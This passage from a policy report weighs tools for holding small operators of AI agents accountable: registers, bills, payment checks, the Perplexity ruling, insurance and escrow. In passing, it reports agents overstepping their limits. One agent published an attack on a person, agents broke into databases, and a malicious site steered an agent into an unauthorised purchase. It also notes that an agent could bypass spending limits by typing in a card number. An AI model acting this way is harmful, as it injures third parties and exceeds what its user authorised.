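A register's main weakness is that it depends on agents identifying themselves. If an agent logs in with its owner's password and writes like a person, the shop has no reason to ask for an identifier, and a court could hardly punish the shop for failing to check. The operators most worth finding are also the least likely to register. MJ Rathbun wasn't negotiating a contract with anyone when it published its attack, so the site that hosted the blog would have had to check.

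Bills in Congress are narrower than Hadfield's proposal. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, released in June 2026, covers agents that act for users on large online platforms. According to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), these agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission and keep real-time records that their users could see. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify protocols for checking an agent's registration, limiting what it may do and withdrawing its permission immediately. A summary from Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), also calls for agents to show websites that they have valid authorisation. An agent that fixes code on a small client's server would fall outside this scheme.

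A House bill would give NIST a year to write standards for identifying agents on a network and the people behind them. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push firms bidding for federal contracts to meet them. A freelancer could ignore the standards unless a client with government work required compliance.

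### Payment networks, platforms and add-on registries

A gatekeeper is a company whose service an agent needs to complete a task. Payment firms have designed some of the most detailed gatekeeper checks, and *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a user who is present approves a specific shopping cart, while a user who is away approves a general instruction with limits. A separate record can show the payment network that an agent took part. In Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, the user signs the limits and the agent signs the final purchase. The payment network can then check the purchase against the limits without seeing the whole order.

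If a user allows an agent to spend up to $60 on printer paper and a malicious website gets it to order a $900 phone, a check like this should stop the payment. It would not help a user who had approved any purchase up to $5,000. The agent could also bypass the check by typing its owner's card number into an ordinary payment form, and the network might then detect nothing unusual. For a small operator who does use the system, the main work is setting sensible limits and approving exceptions.

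Add-on registries could reject harmful skills before anyone installs them, and could have people as well as scanners review the most popular ones. App stores could reject agent programs with unsafe defaults. Operators can often avoid these checks by downloading the software elsewhere.

Websites can also block agents, though not always for safety. Amazon told the AI company Perplexity that its agents were not allowed in Amazon's store. Perplexity released a browser with an agent anyway, and declined to send the short text that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Techdirt points out that privacy tools often withhold such identifiers too, and that Amazon has a commercial motive, since its store encourages people to buy more than they came for.

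A duty to keep out unsafe agents would give large platforms an excuse to keep out competitors' agents. Warner's draft tries to prevent this by requiring platforms with at least 50 million US customers to admit registered agents on fair terms and to explain any refusal.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling on access

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon's site. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order.

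The ruling turned on how the product worked, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains:

1. The user gives the agent a task, such as finding a product.
2. The agent sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The user's own browser sends the requests to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The appeals court reasoned that only a person can "access" a computer under this law and that the agent was a tool, so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The district court had focused on whether Amazon had withdrawn permission, according to JOLT Digest, but the appeals court decided the case on access.

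The ruling is narrow. It concerned a temporary order, so the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win. The court also stressed that it was not creating a legal regime for agents. A company whose servers contact a website directly might get a different result, and websites can still enforce their terms of service through contract law.

By the same logic, a freelancer who runs OpenClaw on her laptop is probably the person who accesses whatever the agent visits. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that to convict her, prosecutors must also show that she knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. If she asked for a list of competitors' prices and the agent broke into a database to get it, she did not know those facts. Possibly nobody is then criminally liable for the break-in, because the developer did not access the database and she did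 not intend the access.

People can be convicted for what their programs do. Robert Morris was convicted under the same law after he released a computer worm in 1988. Techdirt distinguishes his case because he wrote and released the worm himself, with no separate user instructing it.

Lawyers disagree about how far the law covers agents that hack without being told to. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to current law for incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks AI companies can no longer plead ignorance after several such incidents. His argument is much stronger against OpenAI than against a hobbyist whose agent has never done anything similar.

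### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make agent operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. 葉 gives the terms of the bill, called the AI Agent Accountability Act:

| | When they would be liable |
|---|---|
| Operator | Knew that the agent would "recklessly" cause hacking damage or losses |
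| Developer | Took no reasonable precautions against hacking, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack |

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute both developers and operators. The bill would be harder to use against an operator, because "should have known" applies only to developers. An operator who never read the agent's messages could truthfully claim ignorance, so the bill might even reward inattention like that of MJ Rathbun's operator. It would not cover Rathbun's blog post, since publishing an insult isn't hacking. Its prospects are also uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

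Damages do little to deter a judgment-proof operator, but criminal liability could, because the threat of prison does not depend on wealth. However, if the police find one offending operator in ten and can prove knowledge in a fifth of those cases, only 2% face conviction.

Other bills would make it easier to sue developers, who can usually pay. The AI LEAD Act would allow product-liability claims by treating AI systems as products (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Either bill might help a victim who cannot find the operator but can identify the model and show that it was at fault. They would help less against a foreign laboratory that gives its model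 away and has no assets in the United States.

### Delaware's plan for companies run by AI

Delaware is considering a new type of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company, that an AI agent could legally manage. The company could sign contracts, own property and be sued (Stan, 2026, *Delaware AIC*). It would need only one human (Cawley, 2026, *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*).

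Delaware's plan would let AI run companies as a test under state supervision, but many of the records the companies gave regulators would be exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. The plan was still a draft on 19 November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

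Quinn describes a real San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna manages stock, sets prices and hires staff. If such a shop were a company with $1,000 in the bank, an injured customer could normally recover only that $1,000 from it. One person could own 50 such companies and lose only one of them after an accident. A freelancer can already get similar protection by forming an ordinary company, so Delaware would not create this problem, but agents could make it much easier to run many companies at once. Hadfield argues that agents with legal personality would need to hold assets or insurance to pay claims.

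The plan could also improve supervision, because Delaware would know which companies were run by agents and could examine them. No state can do that for agents on private laptops. But operators who wanted to avoid attention would presumably not apply.

### Compulsory insurance and bonds

A government could require operators to prove, before any accident, that money is available to cover the damage, either through insurance or a bond. An insurer covers the loss in return for a premium. A bond's issuer promises to pay up to a set amount if the operator fails to, and can then try to recover the money from the operator.

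For the freelancer in the earlier liability example, a fair premium for full cover would be $2,000 a year. Tightening her agent's permissions would cost her $500 and, if the insurer could verify the change, cut the premium to $1,000, for a total of $1,500. She would then tighten them if the work earned her $3,000, and give up the work if it earned only $1,000. But if the insurer couldn't see the permissions and charged $2,000 either way, she wouldn't spend the $500 to tighten them. Compulsory insurance can therefore remove work that isn't worth its risk without making the remaining work any safer.

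Texas tried something similar with oil and gas wells when it tightened its bonding requirement for producers in the early 2000s. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that about 6% of producers left the market immediately. They were mostly small and more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among the firms that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average. Production shifted towards larger firms, and environmental outcomes, including those related to groundwater contamination, improved sharply.

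This is the reverse of risk migration, because a rule that covered everyone moved work away from small firms that had been leaving part of their costs to others. It is also much better evidence than we have for any agent-specific tool. But an oil well stays in one place and needs a permit, so Texas could tell who had failed to post a bond. Since nobody issues permits for agents, a bonding rule for them would need a marketplace, host or client to ask for proof of a bond.

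An insurance mandate also works only if insurers will sell the cover, and they have been adding exclusions for AI. If no insurer offered a policy at an affordable price, the mandate would amount to a ban on small operators, or at least on those that obeyed it.

### Escrow and the Agentic Risk Standard

Hua and colleagues propose a system called the Agentic Risk Standard, which would arrange protection for each job separately. Part of it is escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until the work passes a check. For jobs where the agent handles the client's money, an underwriter can also cover losses. In one example, a user called Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

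1. Andy and the agent's provider sign terms that include a $2 fee, and Andy pays the fee into escrow.
2. The underwriter charges Andy a $0.20 premium and asks the provider for $1 as security, or collateral.
3. Once both have paid, the system releases Andy's $10 to the agent.
4. An evaluator checks the bank receipt against the agreed terms.
5. If the job succeeded, the provider receives the fee and gets the collateral back. If it failed, Andy gets the fee back and can claim for a covered loss.

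If the underwriter refuses or the provider won't post collateral, Andy can still go ahead at his own risk. The cover is optional, so a careless client can go without it.

In a simulation of the system, the underwriter sets the two amounts from the money at stake (M) and its estimate of the chance of failure (p):

**Collateral = M ÷ (1 + e^(−s(p − m)))**

**Premium = p × (M − collateral) × (1 + λ)**

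The collateral is half of M when p equals m, and s sets how steeply it rises around that point. The underwriter's markup is λ. The table shows the results for a $1,000 job with m = 0.2, s = 10 and no markup. The last column uses the simulation's assumption that providers become less willing to take part as the collateral grows.

| Estimated chance of failure | Collateral | Premium | Chance that the provider posts the collateral |
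|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $182 | $41 | 75% |
| 30% | $731 | $81 | 32% |
| 50% | $953 | $24 | 14% |

The riskiest job has the lowest premium because the provider's own collateral covers nearly all of the loss. Requiring that collateral discourages risky providers, but it also excludes poor ones. A freelancer with $30,000 could not take a $100,000 job with an estimated risk of 50%, because the same terms would require about $95,000 in collateral.

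Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. Without a markup, users bought cover for about 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%. With a 100% markup, they bought cover for 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. These reductions overstate the benefit to users, because the calculation counts a covered loss as zero and leaves out the premium the user paid.

The underwriter lost $1,412 without a markup, but its risk estimates in that run were perfect, so its expected profit was zero and the loss was bad luck. Hua and colleagues take the loss as proof that the underwriter needs a markup. It doesn't show that, though a real underwriter would need one to pay its staff and survive a run of bad luck. Poor risk estimates did far more damage, with the underwriter losing $67,483 when it treated every job as safe. Nobody yet has the failure data to price small operators'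 agents well.

Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation's failure rates and behaviour are invented. Two of Hua's co-authors also work at t54.ai, which publishes the standard's code. The standard's biggest gap is that it protects clients, not outsiders. Hua and colleagues note that harms such as defamation and lost privacy have no agreed price, so somebody in Shambaugh's position would have no claim.

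### How the tools compare

The last column of the table asks whether each tool still works when the operator runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

| Tool | Which small operators it reaches | Cost to a small operator | Evidence | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and monitoring by model providers | Customers of hosted models | A few minutes, some privacy and a risk of wrongful suspension | No measured effect on small operators | Does not work |
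| Safe defaults at hosts and in agent software | Those who leave the settings alone | Very little | Railway's fix after one incident, and one small simulation | Works |
| Agent register | Those whose agents identify themselves | A small fee and some privacy | Proposals only | Works if the other side checks |
| Gatekeeper checks | Those who need the gatekeeper's service | Setup time and some blocked actions | Scanner tests on one add-on registry; no results for payment checks | Works |
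| Liability | Those whom victims can find and who have something to lose | Nothing until a claim, apart from precautions | Mixed results from other hazardous industries | Works against the operator, but is harder to use against the developer |
| Compulsory insurance or bonds | Those who have to show proof of cover | A premium, which may be too high to stay in business | Good for Texas oil and gas, none for agents | Works |
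| Escrow and the Agentic Risk Standard | Those whose clients ask for it | Delayed payment, and collateral on some jobs | One simulation with invented inputs | Works |
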